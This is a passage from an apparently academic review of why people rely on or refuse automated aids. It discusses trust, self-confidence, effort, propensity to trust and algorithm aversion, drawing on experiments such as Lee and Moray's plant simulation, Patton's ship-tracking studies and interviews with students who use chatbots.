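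Critics can fairly object that the rule could explain any choice. If a student turns down a better program, a defender can always say that she values doing the work herself. In the soldier-spotting experiments, some students learned that they and the program had made about the same number of errors. Of these, 71% justified keeping their own answers by saying that the program would not earn them more. The rule gives no reason to prefer either option in that case, and Dzindolet and colleagues suspect that choosing oneself provides an illusion of control. But saying that people value control only redescribes their choice unless researchers test it, for example by measuring how much better the program has to be before people give up their own answers.

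### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee and Moray's 1994 paper provides the classic evidence that people compare a system with themselves. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, and one subsystem sometimes failed under both manual and automatic control. After each session, the operators rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

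Lee and Moray subtracted operators' self-confidence from their trust in the automation. Operators tended to use the automation when the difference was positive and to work by hand when it was negative. An operator who rated her trust at 6 would be likely to use the automation if her self-confidence was 4 and unlikely to if it was 8.

A statistical model accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in operators' use of the three controllers. It combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control. These percentages are not fairly comparable with the 2% to 5% that trust alone explains across studies, because operators rarely switched modes and their usual preference alone would predict their behaviour well. The model shows that trust and self-confidence together fit the operators' choices, but how much each contributes cannot be determined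 from the total.

*Lessons Lost* (2021) describes experiments in which Riley, Parasuraman's co-author, had undergraduates identify characters on a computer as letters or numbers while correcting the random movements of a marker. They could hand the character task to an automated system that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of students used it under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, and the proportion did not fall after the automation failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period of failure.

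The decision rule explains some of this behaviour. Most people can tell a letter from a number almost perfectly, and a system that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Even the 90% system was probably worth using only because it freed attention for the marker, which would explain why more students used it when they were busy. But Dzindolet and colleagues cite Riley's work as evidence that students preferred manual control even when it was clearly not the best strategy. The pilots' behaviour is harder to explain, because they could have done the task by hand. Some may not have realised that the automation was failing. Patton, citing Riley, says that operators struggle to decide when to use automation if its state is unclear.

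Riley also found that students who were more confident in themselves used the automation less, but their accuracy by hand did not correlate with use. De Vries and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2003 with a route-planning task and an optional aid. According to Patton, participants used the aid more when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, but those who had planned routes badly by themselves were no more likely to use it. The rule therefore has to use the value people *believe* an alternative has. This makes the rule more realistic, but it also means that a person can follow it and still make a bad choice.

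On this view, giving people better information about themselves and the system should change their choices. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce tested this in 2000 with the soldier-spotting program. They told participants that the program had performed better, either after each picture, after all 200, or at both times, and this reduced disuse.

A more recent experiment fits this view less well. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found that people who trusted an automated aid less than they trusted themselves still did not do everything by hand. Patton reports that trust influenced reliance in that study but self-confidence did not. The aid was always present, whereas Lee and Moray's operators had to decide whether to switch the automation on. Patton suspects that this decision works differently from deciding whether to rely on an aid that is already there. People who cannot switch an aid off may judge each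 piece of its advice and seldom ask whether they would manage better without it.

### Making the task harder

Patton ran three experiments on the decision to switch an aid on, using larger samples than most earlier work. They are useful here because making a task harder makes doing it oneself a worse option, so the aid can compare better even if people's opinion of it stays the same.

In the first experiment, 155 undergraduates worked in a simulated warehouse. On one half of the screen, a truck filled with packages over 19 to 29 seconds, and participants then had three seconds to dispatch it. On the other half, they matched four-letter package codes. Patton used letters that looked alike in a harder version of the matching task. An optional aid displayed "dispatch" when it classified the truck as full, and it was right about 86% of the time. After trying each version with and without the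 aid, participants decided whether to have the aid on for another block.

Participants' accuracy fell from 93% to 81% in matching and from 63% to 57% in dispatching. But the share who switched on the aid was similar in the two versions, at 55% and 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. Self-confidence was also about the same, at 6.55 out of 10 in the easy version and 6.33 in the hard one. Participants did worse but didn't conclude that they had become worse at dispatching trucks, so by their own estimate, the alternative to using the aid had not changed.

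Participants who never used the aid trusted it less than the others did, but those who used it twice trusted it no more than those who used it once. Groups that used the aid more often had less self-confidence. The groups differed most clearly in the gap between self-confidence and trust.

On average, though, participants rated their self-confidence about a point higher than their trust, and more than half still switched on the aid. A rule that people use an aid only when their trust exceeds their self-confidence would have predicted less use. One reason may be that participants could watch the truck themselves while also using the alert, so the relevant comparison was between working with the aid and working without it. A 6 for trust also may not mean the same amount of confidence as a 6 for self-confidence.

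Participants who had first done the task by hand chose the aid more often than those who had started with the aid, although the gap between trust and self-confidence was almost the same in both groups. Patton suggests that the aid's benefit was more noticeable to people who had already worked without it. If so, people's sense of what an aid adds can affect their choice in a way that ratings of trust and self-confidence do not measure.

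In the second experiment, Patton recruited 51 people online to find a hostile ship that was hunting or shadowing their own. The screen showed 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships, and an optional aid highlighted suspects. The aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. Participants used it on 52% of the trials with five ships and 63% of those with twenty. Patton detected no overall effect across the four levels of difficulty, so the difference between five and twenty ships is modest evidence.

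People who were bad at the task used the aid no more than people who were good at it (the correlation was .007), and people it helped more did not clearly use it more (.20). Some participants left it off even though accuracy without it was below 20%. The correlation between use and the difference between trust and self-confidence was .27, just short of statistical significance. Patton treats this as a replication of Lee and Moray, which is a slightly stronger claim than a sample of 50 supports.

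The third experiment produced the clearest evidence for the alternatives view. Ninety people did the ship task with 2, 15 or 28 ships, and Patton analysed data from 86 of them. Half saw 2 ships before they saw 15, and the other half saw 28 first. Patton expected this starting point to change how hard 15 ships seemed, but it did not. The number of ships, however, had a large effect on how much people used the aid.

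| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with and without the aid | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Use of the aid when optional | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Average trust in the aid | 3.20 | 3.21 and 3.34 | 3.49 |
| Average self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.43 and 2.31 | 2.17 |

*The two ratings for 15 ships come from the group that started with 2 ships and the group that started with 28.*

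When the number of ships rose from 2 to 15, trust in the aid stayed the same, self-confidence dropped by almost a point, and use of the aid rose sharply. The trust view doesn't easily explain why people relied more on a system they trusted no more than before. The aid was probably less accurate with more ships, since in the second experiment it picked the right ship 89% of the time among five and 62% among twenty.

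The result fits the decision rule, but not perfectly. In the second experiment, the aid improved accuracy by a similar amount at every level of difficulty, so people may have used it more when the task was harder without gaining more correct answers from it. They may have wanted to avoid the effort of tracking many ships by eye, or they may have noticed their own poor performance but overlooked the aid's. Schwark and colleagues found in 2010 that telling people a trial would be difficult made them agree more often with an automated system, whether or not the trial was difficult.

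Differences between people were much harder to predict. In the third experiment, use of the aid correlated .12 with trust, −.28 with self-confidence and .32 with trust minus self-confidence. When the analysis included the number of ships, self-confidence still predicted use but trust did not. Each extra point of self-confidence lowered the odds of using the aid by about 36%, and going from 2 to 15 ships roughly doubled them.

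A correlation of .32 means that the comparison accounts for about 10% of the variation in use. Patton also asked participants directly whether the automation was better than them at the task, which is close to the question people would be answering if they followed the decision rule. Their answers had a correlation of .24 with use, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. If people mostly chose whichever they thought more accurate, the correlation should be far higher. Participants also gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted their opinions to match their choices.

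These results support the alternatives view as an explanation of why the same people rely on a system more in some situations than in others. They give it much less support as an explanation of differences between people. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025) likewise says that people often make suboptimal decisions about when to use automation, and notes earlier suggestions that they misjudge how hard the task is.

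### When a good aid costs too much effort

The effort of using a system can also explain why people turn down one they consider excellent. In a 1993 paper subtitled "Why an 'Aid' Can (and Should) Go Unused", Kirlik analysed aids such as autopilots, which take over one task while the operator deals with others. Such an aid removes some work but adds the work of programming it and switching it on and off. Kirlik modelled how a well-adapted operator would behave, varying three features of the aid and three of the surrounding work. In some conditions, the best strategy was to leave the aid off.

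Suppose an operator can do a task by hand in 20 seconds. An aid that never makes a mistake takes 15 seconds to program and 7 seconds to check and switch off. Using it would take her 22 seconds, so she does better without it, even if she trusts it completely. If the same task took two minutes by hand, the aid would save her 98 seconds, with no change in her trust.

Lee and See cite Kirlik to explain how someone can trust automation and still not use it. The effort of changing modes, called cognitive overhead, can also keep people relying on automation. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that it discourages people from switching either to automation or back to manual control. This may be one reason operators in the plant experiments changed modes so rarely. In a small study by Harris and colleagues, described by Patton, participants trained for seven hours changed the level of automation more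 often than newcomers, partly because switching had become easier.

Kirlik's analysis shows that leaving a good aid unused can be sensible, but researchers must measure the effort involved before concluding that it is sensible in a particular case. In Patton's warehouse study, participants chose once whether to use the aid for a whole block of trials, so switching it on took negligible effort, but around four in ten still declined it.

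### Choosing between a person and a machine

In most of these experiments, participants can only use the system or do the task themselves, but outside the laboratory people can often ask someone else. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave participants an X-ray screening task with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Both advised at the same time and could contradict each other.

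Participants often rejected useful advice from both the automation and the human adviser. Among those who did rely on advice, people who liked the automation more than the human shifted their reliance towards it during the first half of the task. In the second half, reliance had no detectable relation to how much they liked or trusted one adviser relative to the other.

Many people fell back on their own judgement. Among the rest, how much they liked each adviser predicted which one they followed early on. This counts against a version of the alternatives view in which people compare options only by expected accuracy, because we would then expect their relative trust in the two advisers to predict their choice. The result is compatible with a version in which people prefer to decide for themselves, but only if that preference is strong enough to outweigh the mistakes it causes.

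*In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, examines a similar conflict. In the study, 126 students had to find the safest of three routes for a military convoy. A map recommended one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Students who felt a heavier workload trusted the map less, and students who saw the task as riskier trusted the officer more. Pearson and colleagues suggest that a busy person may not find it worth the effort to judge whether the map is trustworthy, which would extend Kirlik's idea from using a system to judging one.

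The experiment did not analyse which source people followed, so it provides no direct evidence about reliance. The workload ratings were also unreliable, because answers to the different questions did not agree well. But the results make it harder to separate trust from circumstances. If pressure changes both people's trust in a system and their options, either could explain a change in reliance under pressure.

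### Changing reliance without changing trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed 127 studies published between 2002 and 2013 and proposed conditions under which trust matters more or less for reliance. In Patton's account of their theory, several features of a situation can change reliance without changing trust, including the effort of engaging the system, the alternatives to it, time limits, and the operator's awareness of the situation and physical well-being. Trust and reliance should also be less closely related when people cannot judge how much the system is helping them or have little freedom to decide.

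If the driver had an hour to spare, for example, she might ask for directions instead of following the app, even though her opinion of the app was the same.

A proper test of the claim would change one of these conditions and measure both trust and reliance. Not all the studies in Hoff and Bashir's review did this. The review included studies that measured trust or a behaviour related to it, and a study that recorded only behaviour cannot show that trust stayed the same. Researchers had tested some parts of the theory much more than others.

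Workload is the most studied factor, and it bears on the claim about time limits because a busy person has less time for each decision. With aids that are always present, people usually rely on automation more as the work gets harder. Patton found only three usable studies that changed workload and measured trust, and their results conflicted. In one, Chien and colleagues found that heavier workload raised both trust and compliance with the aid's alarms, but people relied most on the absence of an alarm when workload was light. In another, Zhang and Yang found that workload affected neither trust nor reliance.

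Kirlik's model provides a clear argument that the effort of engaging a system affects reliance, but it includes no trust ratings. Patton's third experiment provides better evidence on the role of alternatives. When unaided performance got worse, reliance rose even though trust stayed the same, as Hoff and Bashir's theory predicts. However, the experiment addresses only how good an alternative is, because all the participants still had one.

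Some indirect evidence supports the idea that people need to see how much a system helps them. Patton's participants learned after each trial whether their answer was right, but not whether a mistake was theirs or the aid's. This could explain why those who gained most from the aid did not clearly use it more.

The studies discussed here offer the least direct evidence about decisional freedom, meaning the operator's freedom to choose whether to rely on the system. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust can explain the effect of a system's errors on reliance only when the operator clearly has a choice and has something at risk. This is plausible, since a person who has no choice will rely on the system at any level of trust. To test it, researchers would need to compare people who are free to refuse a system with people who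 are not, and measure trust in both groups.

### Following a robot in an evacuation

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reported that people relied on a robot that had just failed in front of them. The robot led each participant to a meeting room, but for half of them it first went into the wrong room and circled there. Later, a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. The robot pointed towards an exit that the participants had not used, although they could have left by the door they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it go wrong.

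These people had recently walked through another exit and could easily have used it, so they don't seem to have relied on the system for want of anything better, even though people in smoke have little time and poor information. The alarm could have made them forget the other exit, so that they *felt* they had no alternative. But the experiment provides no direct evidence of this, and the way one came in is about the easiest exit to remember.

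Robinette and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust. Overtrust would explain why people followed the robot, but inferring trust from their following it raises again the problem of measuring an attitude by behaviour. It is also unclear how much the robot's earlier mistake should have lowered trust in its emergency directions. A participant could reasonably think that a robot bad at finding meeting rooms might still have the fire exits stored in its memory.

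Obedience is at least as plausible an explanation. The experimenters had asked participants to follow the robot, and it carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide. Participants may have assumed that whoever ran the building had approved its directions, and the researchers suggested that people may have seen the robot as an authority figure. Some participants may also have suspected that the emergency was part of the experiment and so seen little risk in following the robot.

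In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in. This makes it even less likely that they compared the exits carefully, but it doesn't show whether they trusted the robot too much or were obeying it. Researchers could learn more by asking about trust before the alarm, replacing the robot with an ordinary sign in some trials, and introducing it to some participants without telling them to follow it. The study is poor evidence that people rely on a system when they have nothing better, because its participants had a good alternative and did not take it.

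### Experiments that leave people no alternative

None of the experiments described above removed the alternative entirely. The plant operators, Riley's students and Patton's participants could always work by hand, and Merritt and colleagues' screeners could ignore both advisers. These studies changed how good or how laborious an alternative was, or only recorded how people felt about it. According to Patton, few researchers after Riley, Lee and Moray, and Muir and Moray have studied the choice to turn automation on or off.

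This is a serious gap, because the view's clearest prediction is about people who have nothing else. An experimenter could ask people to answer questions about a text in a language they can't read, with only a translation program to help. They would first estimate how often the program was right. They would then gain money for each right answer and lose the same amount for each wrong one, but could skip any question. A second group would do the same but could also pay for a human translator.

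When gains and losses are equal, the decision rule predicts that people in the first group will use the program if they think it is right more than half the time, even if they consider it poor. It also predicts that many of them would abandon the program if they were in the second group and the translator was cheap enough. If trust alone determined reliance, people who thought equally well of the program would use it equally often in both groups.

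Such an experiment should also record how people use the program, because trust may still affect how they use it even when it no longer affects whether they do. Patton argues that an operator who must depend on a system she distrusts may feel more stress and watch it more closely, which takes attention from her other work. An operator who trusts the same system could rely on it just as much and have more attention for her other work.

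## The view that some people withhold reliance because they are slow to trust

In Patton's experiments, people with the same aid and task often made opposite choices about using the aid, and their trust and self-confidence explained only a small part of the difference. Some researchers try to explain the rest by trust propensity, a disposition people have before they encounter the aid. On this view, a person with low trust propensity will turn down a working system that a less wary person in the same position would use.

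A person with a low propensity to trust should hesitate to rely on a system before she has seen it do anything. She should also hesitate with many kinds of system, such as navigation apps, alarms and diagnostic programs, even when they work well. Someone who stops using a system after watching it fail is responding to that system.

### Rotter's scale and trust between people

In 1967 the psychologist Julian Rotter published the Interpersonal Trust Scale, a questionnaire about how far people expect others to keep their word. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, give two typical items. One is "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises." The other recommends caution with strangers until they prove trustworthy. Rotter thought that people generalise from one experience to the next, so someone whose parents and teachers mostly kept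 their promises will tend to expect the same of a new employer.

Lee and See report an internal consistency of .76 for the scale and a test-retest reliability of .56 over seven months. Internal consistency measures how well the answers to different items agree, and a value of .76 is usually taken to mean that about a quarter of the variation in scores is measurement error. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .56 means that about 69 of every 100 people who score in the top half the first time will do so again seven months later.

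Measurement error accounts for part of that movement. A scale with 24% error would give a retest correlation of only about .76 even if people's dispositions did not change at all. Dividing the observed correlation of .56 by .76 gives .74, a rough estimate of how closely the dispositions themselves correlate across the seven months. People therefore seem to have a lasting tendency to trust or distrust others, but it shifts more than a fixed trait would.

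Mayer, Davis and Schoorman called this tendency "propensity to trust". They describe it as stable, a slightly stronger claim than Rotter's figures support. In their model, propensity affects how much someone trusts a particular party, especially before they know anything about that party. Trust and perceived risk then determine whether the person takes a risk. They mention people who repeatedly trust in situations where most people would not, and others who refuse to trust in most situations even when the circumstances favour it.

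Propensity to trust does predict some behaviour between people. Mayer and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Conlon and Mayer in which scores on Rotter's scale were related to how people behaved and performed in a simulated agency. Evans and Revelle (2008), in *Survey and behavioral measurements of interpersonal trust*, tested a newer questionnaire against the Investment Game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who receives a multiple of it and may return some or none. They conclude that differences between people can help predict trusting behaviour.

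The game suits the idea well because a player who knows nothing about the other player must rely mostly on general expectations. But people who use a machine soon learn something about it. Lee and See cite work by McKnight and colleagues suggesting that propensity to trust matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship develops.

### Measuring readiness to trust machines

People who trust other people easily do not necessarily trust machines easily. *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why* (2013), by Merritt and colleagues, includes a six-item scale of how readily people trust machines. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" and "It is easy for me to trust machines to do their job." Another item, "For the most part, I distrust machines," is worded in the opposite direction.

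A low score on such a scale may come from experience rather than temperament. A worker may distrust machines mostly because the ones at her workplace keep breaking down. Lee and See describe a 1996 study in which Riley found that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. Pilots and students differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that readiness to trust machines comes partly from working with them.

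Another problem is that questionnaires use "machine" and "automation" interchangeably, as Hass (2019) points out in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?* Hass notes that a toaster is a form of automation, although most people would call it a machine. If one respondent is thinking of toasters and another of autopilots, their scores will differ even if they are equally wary of both.

Jessup and colleagues (2019), in *The Measurement of the Propensity to Trust Automation*, argue that questions measuring this propensity should ask specifically about automation. Research on attitudes and intentions has found that direct, specific questions are less ambiguous and predict behaviour better. For instance, a person's opinion of swimming on Friday predicts whether she will swim that day better than her opinion of exercise in general does.

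Wording can also be too specific. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, measured what they call trust propensity with the Human-Computer Trust Scale. In one set of surveys, 711 people watched a short video about police use of facial recognition and then rated that technology. In another, 227 people did the same for payment by facial recognition. A respondent who gave police facial recognition a low rating might be wary of all technology or object only to police surveillance. These scores therefore reflect something closer to initial trust in one kind of system than to a general readiness to trust.

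The scores also sort people only roughly. Beltrão and colleagues asked participants to describe their trust by choosing one of seven phrases, from complete trust to complete distrust. The average scores differed reliably between all the categories in both studies only after the researchers merged the seven phrases into four categories.

*Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) shifts the general question from how readily people trust others to how readily they trust automated technology. In an online study of 669 people, it compared the two propensities and derived a short scale for trust in technology. This lets researchers distinguish people who are wary in general from those who are wary only of automation.

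### Trust before and after using a luggage screener

In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, Merritt and Ilgen (2008) examined trust before and after experience with a system. They had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and decide whether to use an automated aid. The students answered the same six questions about trust at different times. Merritt and Ilgen call the initial trust "dispositional" and the trust after use "history-based". They also measured the students' propensity to trust machines in general.

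The initial and later trust ratings related differently to other variables, even though the questions were identical. This may be because people judge an aid by what they expect of machines until they have seen it work, and then by its record. A study that measures trust only at the end of a session could therefore miss much of the influence of propensity to trust.

Students also perceived the aid differently when its actual characteristics were the same. Their perceptions accounted for 52% of the variation in trust beyond what those characteristics explained. The same students supplied both the perceptions and the trust ratings, and the similarity of the questions may account for part of that share, as in the study of financial advice by Kapadia and colleagues.

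Merritt and Ilgen conclude that knowing people's propensity to trust machines and how extraverted they are can improve predictions of whether they will use automation. However, they found that user characteristics, machine characteristics and use interacted, so the effect of a disposition depended partly on the machine.

A finding that propensity to trust helps predict use does not establish that it causes disuse. Suppose trusting people use a good aid for 70% of bags and wary people use it for 50%, while both groups use a bad aid for 40%. This would support the view, because the wary people would be refusing an aid that works. If the 20-point gap appeared only with the bad aid, propensity would still help predict use, but the wary people would be showing good judgement.

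Drzakowski used a very similar task for a dissertation at Michigan State University. The 253 undergraduates in the study searched X-ray images for guns and knives and could use an automatic screener. Trust in the screener and positive feelings towards it both had significant effects on its use. This supports a link between trust and use but does not show that the trust came from a general disposition. Ilgen worked at the same university, so the two studies may share some participants and should not count as fully independent evidence.

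### Army aviators and automation in a flight task

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) measured propensity to trust automation, trust in a particular system and several kinds of use in the same people. The participants were 17 active-duty US Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. The aviators completed six items about their general trust in automation, adapted from a technology questionnaire by Jessup and colleagues, and then completed four simulator trials of about five minutes each.

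In every trial, the aviators had to monitor a system, handle communications, track a target and manage resources, all at once. Automation was available for each task, and it was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two. After each trial, the aviators filled in a 12-item checklist about their trust in the automation.

Ranes and colleagues measured use in three ways. Delegation meant switching the automation on without a prompt. Compliance meant switching it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on a task dropped too low. Reliance was the share of time the automation was on.

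Aviators with a higher propensity to trust trusted the automation more during the experiment. Each additional point on the propensity questionnaire was associated with 1.38 more points on the trust checklist (p = .047). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 2.74, so the true association could be twice as strong or close to zero.

Neither aviators' propensity to trust nor their trust in the particular system detectably predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. The lowest p-value in the six comparisons was .386, well above the usual .05 threshold. The automation seems to have been worth using, because aviators scored better when it was on for longer.

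The type of task made much more difference. Each task came up 68 times across all aviators and trials. They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavier workload.

With 17 people, the study could detect only a strong relation between propensity and use. As a rough guide, a simple correlation in a sample of that size has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were .3, a study like this would find it only about one time in five. Four trials per person measure each aviator's behaviour more precisely but do not add people with different levels of propensity. The result therefore makes it unlikely that propensity largely determined use in this setting, but a modest effect is still possible.

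The setting may also have weakened the effect of propensity to trust. The aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that they considered both good enough. If the aviators were too busy to respond to a difference of 20 percentage points, they may also have been too busy to act on a vague wariness of machines. It is also possible that few professional pilots are very wary of automation.

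### Low propensity, low trust and low reliance

There is considerably better evidence that a low propensity to trust lowers people's trust in a system than that it lowers their reliance on a system that works.

Ranes and colleagues found that propensity to trust predicted trust in a particular system, and Hass found that users' characteristics predicted their trust attitudes in a medical screening task. Chung and Yang (2024) studied 130 people who did a surveillance task with an automated threat detector. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, they identified three patterns in how trust changed over time and used personal characteristics to predict which pattern a person would follow. Their survey covered 12 constructs, so their results concern personality and attitudes broadly, not just propensity to trust.

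However, Lee and See cite work by Couch and Jones that found no reliable relation between people's general trust in others and their trust in particular partners. Questionnaires about machines may also exaggerate the link between propensity and trust, because a person who tends to choose high numbers will score high on both, whatever she thinks of the system. Propensity probably affects trust, particularly at first, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

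The evidence that a low propensity to trust makes people refuse systems that work is much weaker. Hass found that the characteristics that predicted trust did not significantly predict use of the automation. Ranes and colleagues found the same with different participants and a different task. Beltrão and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, say that propensity can influence behaviour but that how much is still uncertain. Merritt and Ilgen's results support the idea more, but they show that the effect depends on the machine.

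These null results are to be expected if propensity affects reliance only by changing trust, as the model of Mayer and colleagues implies. In that case, the correlation between propensity and reliance should roughly equal the correlation between propensity and trust multiplied by the correlation between trust and reliance. Suppose the correlation between propensity and trust is .5, close to what the aviators' results imply. The table shows the resulting correlation between propensity and reliance for two of the correlations between trust and reliance reported earlier.

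| Correlation of trust with reliance | Expected correlation of propensity with reliance | People needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| .15, Patton's average | .075 | about 1,400 |
| .425, from Warren and colleagues | .21 | about 170 |

With Patton's average, even Merritt and Ilgen's 255 students would be far too few to detect an effect, and a study of 17 aviators would reveal almost nothing. But this does little to support the view that propensity is a main cause of disuse, because a correlation of .075 would account for about half of one percent of the variation in reliance. Propensity could matter more if it also affects behaviour directly, for example if wary people never try a system and so never form much of an opinion of it.

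The view also requires that propensity to trust affect the use of good systems in particular. A person who relies less on every system will miss some good ones but also avoid some bad ones. Studies of trust between people give some reason to expect wary people to do worse than that. According to Lee and See, people with a high propensity to trust are no more gullible than others, and in one study they were better at predicting who was trustworthy. Singh and colleagues (1993) reported a similarly surprising result with automation, and *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) examined whether people who expect automation to be trustworthy adjust their trust better.

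### Other reasons for refusing a system that works

If someone refuses a good system, low propensity is only one possible reason, and experiments have supported others more directly.

Someone who withholds reliance may have seen the automation make a mistake. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies that used a soldier-spotting task. Students at first considered the automated aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. An explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

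General wariness explains these results poorly, because the students began by trusting the aid. A short explanation is also unlikely to change a long-standing disposition, so the explanation's effect suggests that people were reacting to what they thought the errors meant. Someone who sees a program miss an obvious soldier may conclude that it is broken. If she knows that the program searches for contrasts and that a shadow can cause an error, she can infer less from the same mistake about how it will do on the next picture.

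Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) found a similar reaction, which they call algorithm aversion, to statistical forecasts. In five studies, participants saw an algorithm make forecasts, a human make forecasts, both or neither, then chose whether to tie their pay to the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. People who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

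People who had not seen the algorithm perform were more willing to use it than people who had just watched it beat a human. The experimenters decided who saw it perform, so a difference in propensity to trust between the groups is an unlikely explanation. If low propensity were the main reason people refuse algorithms, those who had not seen it perform should have been at least as reluctant as those who had. Propensity could still help explain why some people within each group chose the algorithm and others did not.

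People may also refuse automation because they expect machines to be perfect, an expectation researchers call the perfect automation schema. Someone who thinks a working program never makes mistakes will treat one mistake as proof that it does not work, even though she accepts that competent people make mistakes. She can then seem wary of machines although she started with too much confidence in them.

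In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015), Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire that measures high expectations of automation separately from all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or is useless. In two studies, people who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after an aid made errors. High expectations had no significant association with the loss. The loss therefore seems to depend on how someone interprets a failure, and high expectations alone may do little harm.

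People may also refuse a system because they think they can do better themselves, a belief that also helps explain who switches an aid on. A surgeon who turns down a diagnostic program may be confident in her own diagnosis and still use an autopilot, a translation program and a navigation app without hesitation. Others may refuse a system because they want to master the task. Hass's models of the medical screening task included both the desire for mastery and confidence in the automation as possible links between people's trust before the task and their use of the automation.

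### Telling these explanations apart

Any of these explanations could account for a single refusal. They differ in what they predict about when the person refuses and which other systems she refuses, as the table shows for a system that works well but not perfectly.

| Reason for refusing | Before seeing the system perform | After seeing it make an error | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low propensity | She hesitates or refuses | She still refuses | She hesitates over most of them |
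| Reaction to a visible error | She uses it | She stops, unless she has a good explanation | She uses those she has not seen fail |
| All-or-none thinking | She uses it | She stops, perhaps after one error | She drops each one when it fails |
| Self-confidence | She refuses if she thinks she is good at the task | She still refuses | She uses them for tasks she thinks she is bad at |

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with one system and one task, which cannot show whether people are reluctant to trust machines in general or object to that system. Some of the students who rejected the better soldier-spotting program, for example, may have been wary of all machines, but finding out would have required offering them others. The high rate of refusal also suggests that most of the students shared a reason, and propensity to trust better explains why people in the same situation differ.

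A more informative experiment would measure people's propensity to trust several weeks beforehand, so that the questions did not influence their choices. Participants would then be paid to do several unrelated tasks, such as reading X-ray images, planning routes and forecasting sales. For each task they could use a program that was more accurate than they were. The experimenters would show a random half of them one of the program's errors before they first chose whether to use it. They would also give participants easier or harder practice problems to vary how good they believed themselves to be.

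If a low propensity to trust causes disuse, people with low scores should refuse more of the programs than others, including programs they have never seen fail and programs for tasks they think they do badly. If they refuse only after an error, their reaction to errors is the better explanation. The experiment should also include some programs that perform worse than the participants. Participants would earn more money by refusing those, and someone who refused the good and bad programs equally often would be wary but no better at telling them apart.

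## Whether people outside the laboratory rely on systems they distrust

Most of the experiments described so far gave people an alternative to the automation, but outside the laboratory some people have none. A patient may have no doctor to ask, and a worker may have to use whatever software the employer has bought. These cases are more like that of the driver with the bad navigation app, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody controls the circumstances.

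### What would count as evidence

Suppose a woman who says she distrusts chatbots asks one about a rash late one evening, then follows its advice to apply a cream and wait a week. She might do this because she has no doctor, because she trusts chatbots about rashes but not in general, or because she prefers an instant answer even though a doctor could see her the next morning.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how much the person trusted this kind of answer, whether they acted on it, and what alternatives they had, including how soon each was available and what it cost. Convenience and lack of an alternative differ only in degree, because under the decision rule a delay or a fee is just another disadvantage of the alternative. A researcher could reasonably separate them by counting an alternative as missing if the person could not have got it in time to help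 or could not have afforded it.

Acting on the answer matters because people also use chatbots without relying on them. If someone asks a chatbot about her symptoms and then checks everything it said with a doctor, the chatbot has little influence on what she does.

The researcher would also need to compare distrustful people who have no doctor with equally distrustful people who do. If 40% of those without a doctor followed a chatbot's advice and only 15% of those with one did, lacking a doctor would be a good explanation for the reliance. It would not be a good explanation if both rates were 15%. The researcher would have to measure distrust, access to a doctor and reliance in the same people, because a third of users could distrust chatbots and a sixth could have no doctor without any user being in both groups.

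### Students who trust their teachers but ask a chatbot

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, come close to this test in 60- to 75-minute interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering topics, one from a human source and one from an AI system, and either could be wrong. They saw the pairs first without labels, then once with correct labels and once with swapped labels, in either order. They chose the explanation they preferred, rated their confidence from 0 to 10 and explained their reasons.

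The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI but turned to AI more often. One student (P8 in the paper) called AI "terrible at math" but still used it because, when she was stuck at 2 AM, "AI is my only option." Another (P2) said that teaching assistants knew the subject but that he didn't want to bother them. A third (P6) knew that AI makes mistakes and said he used it more than he probably should because "I can check it privately without anyone judging me."

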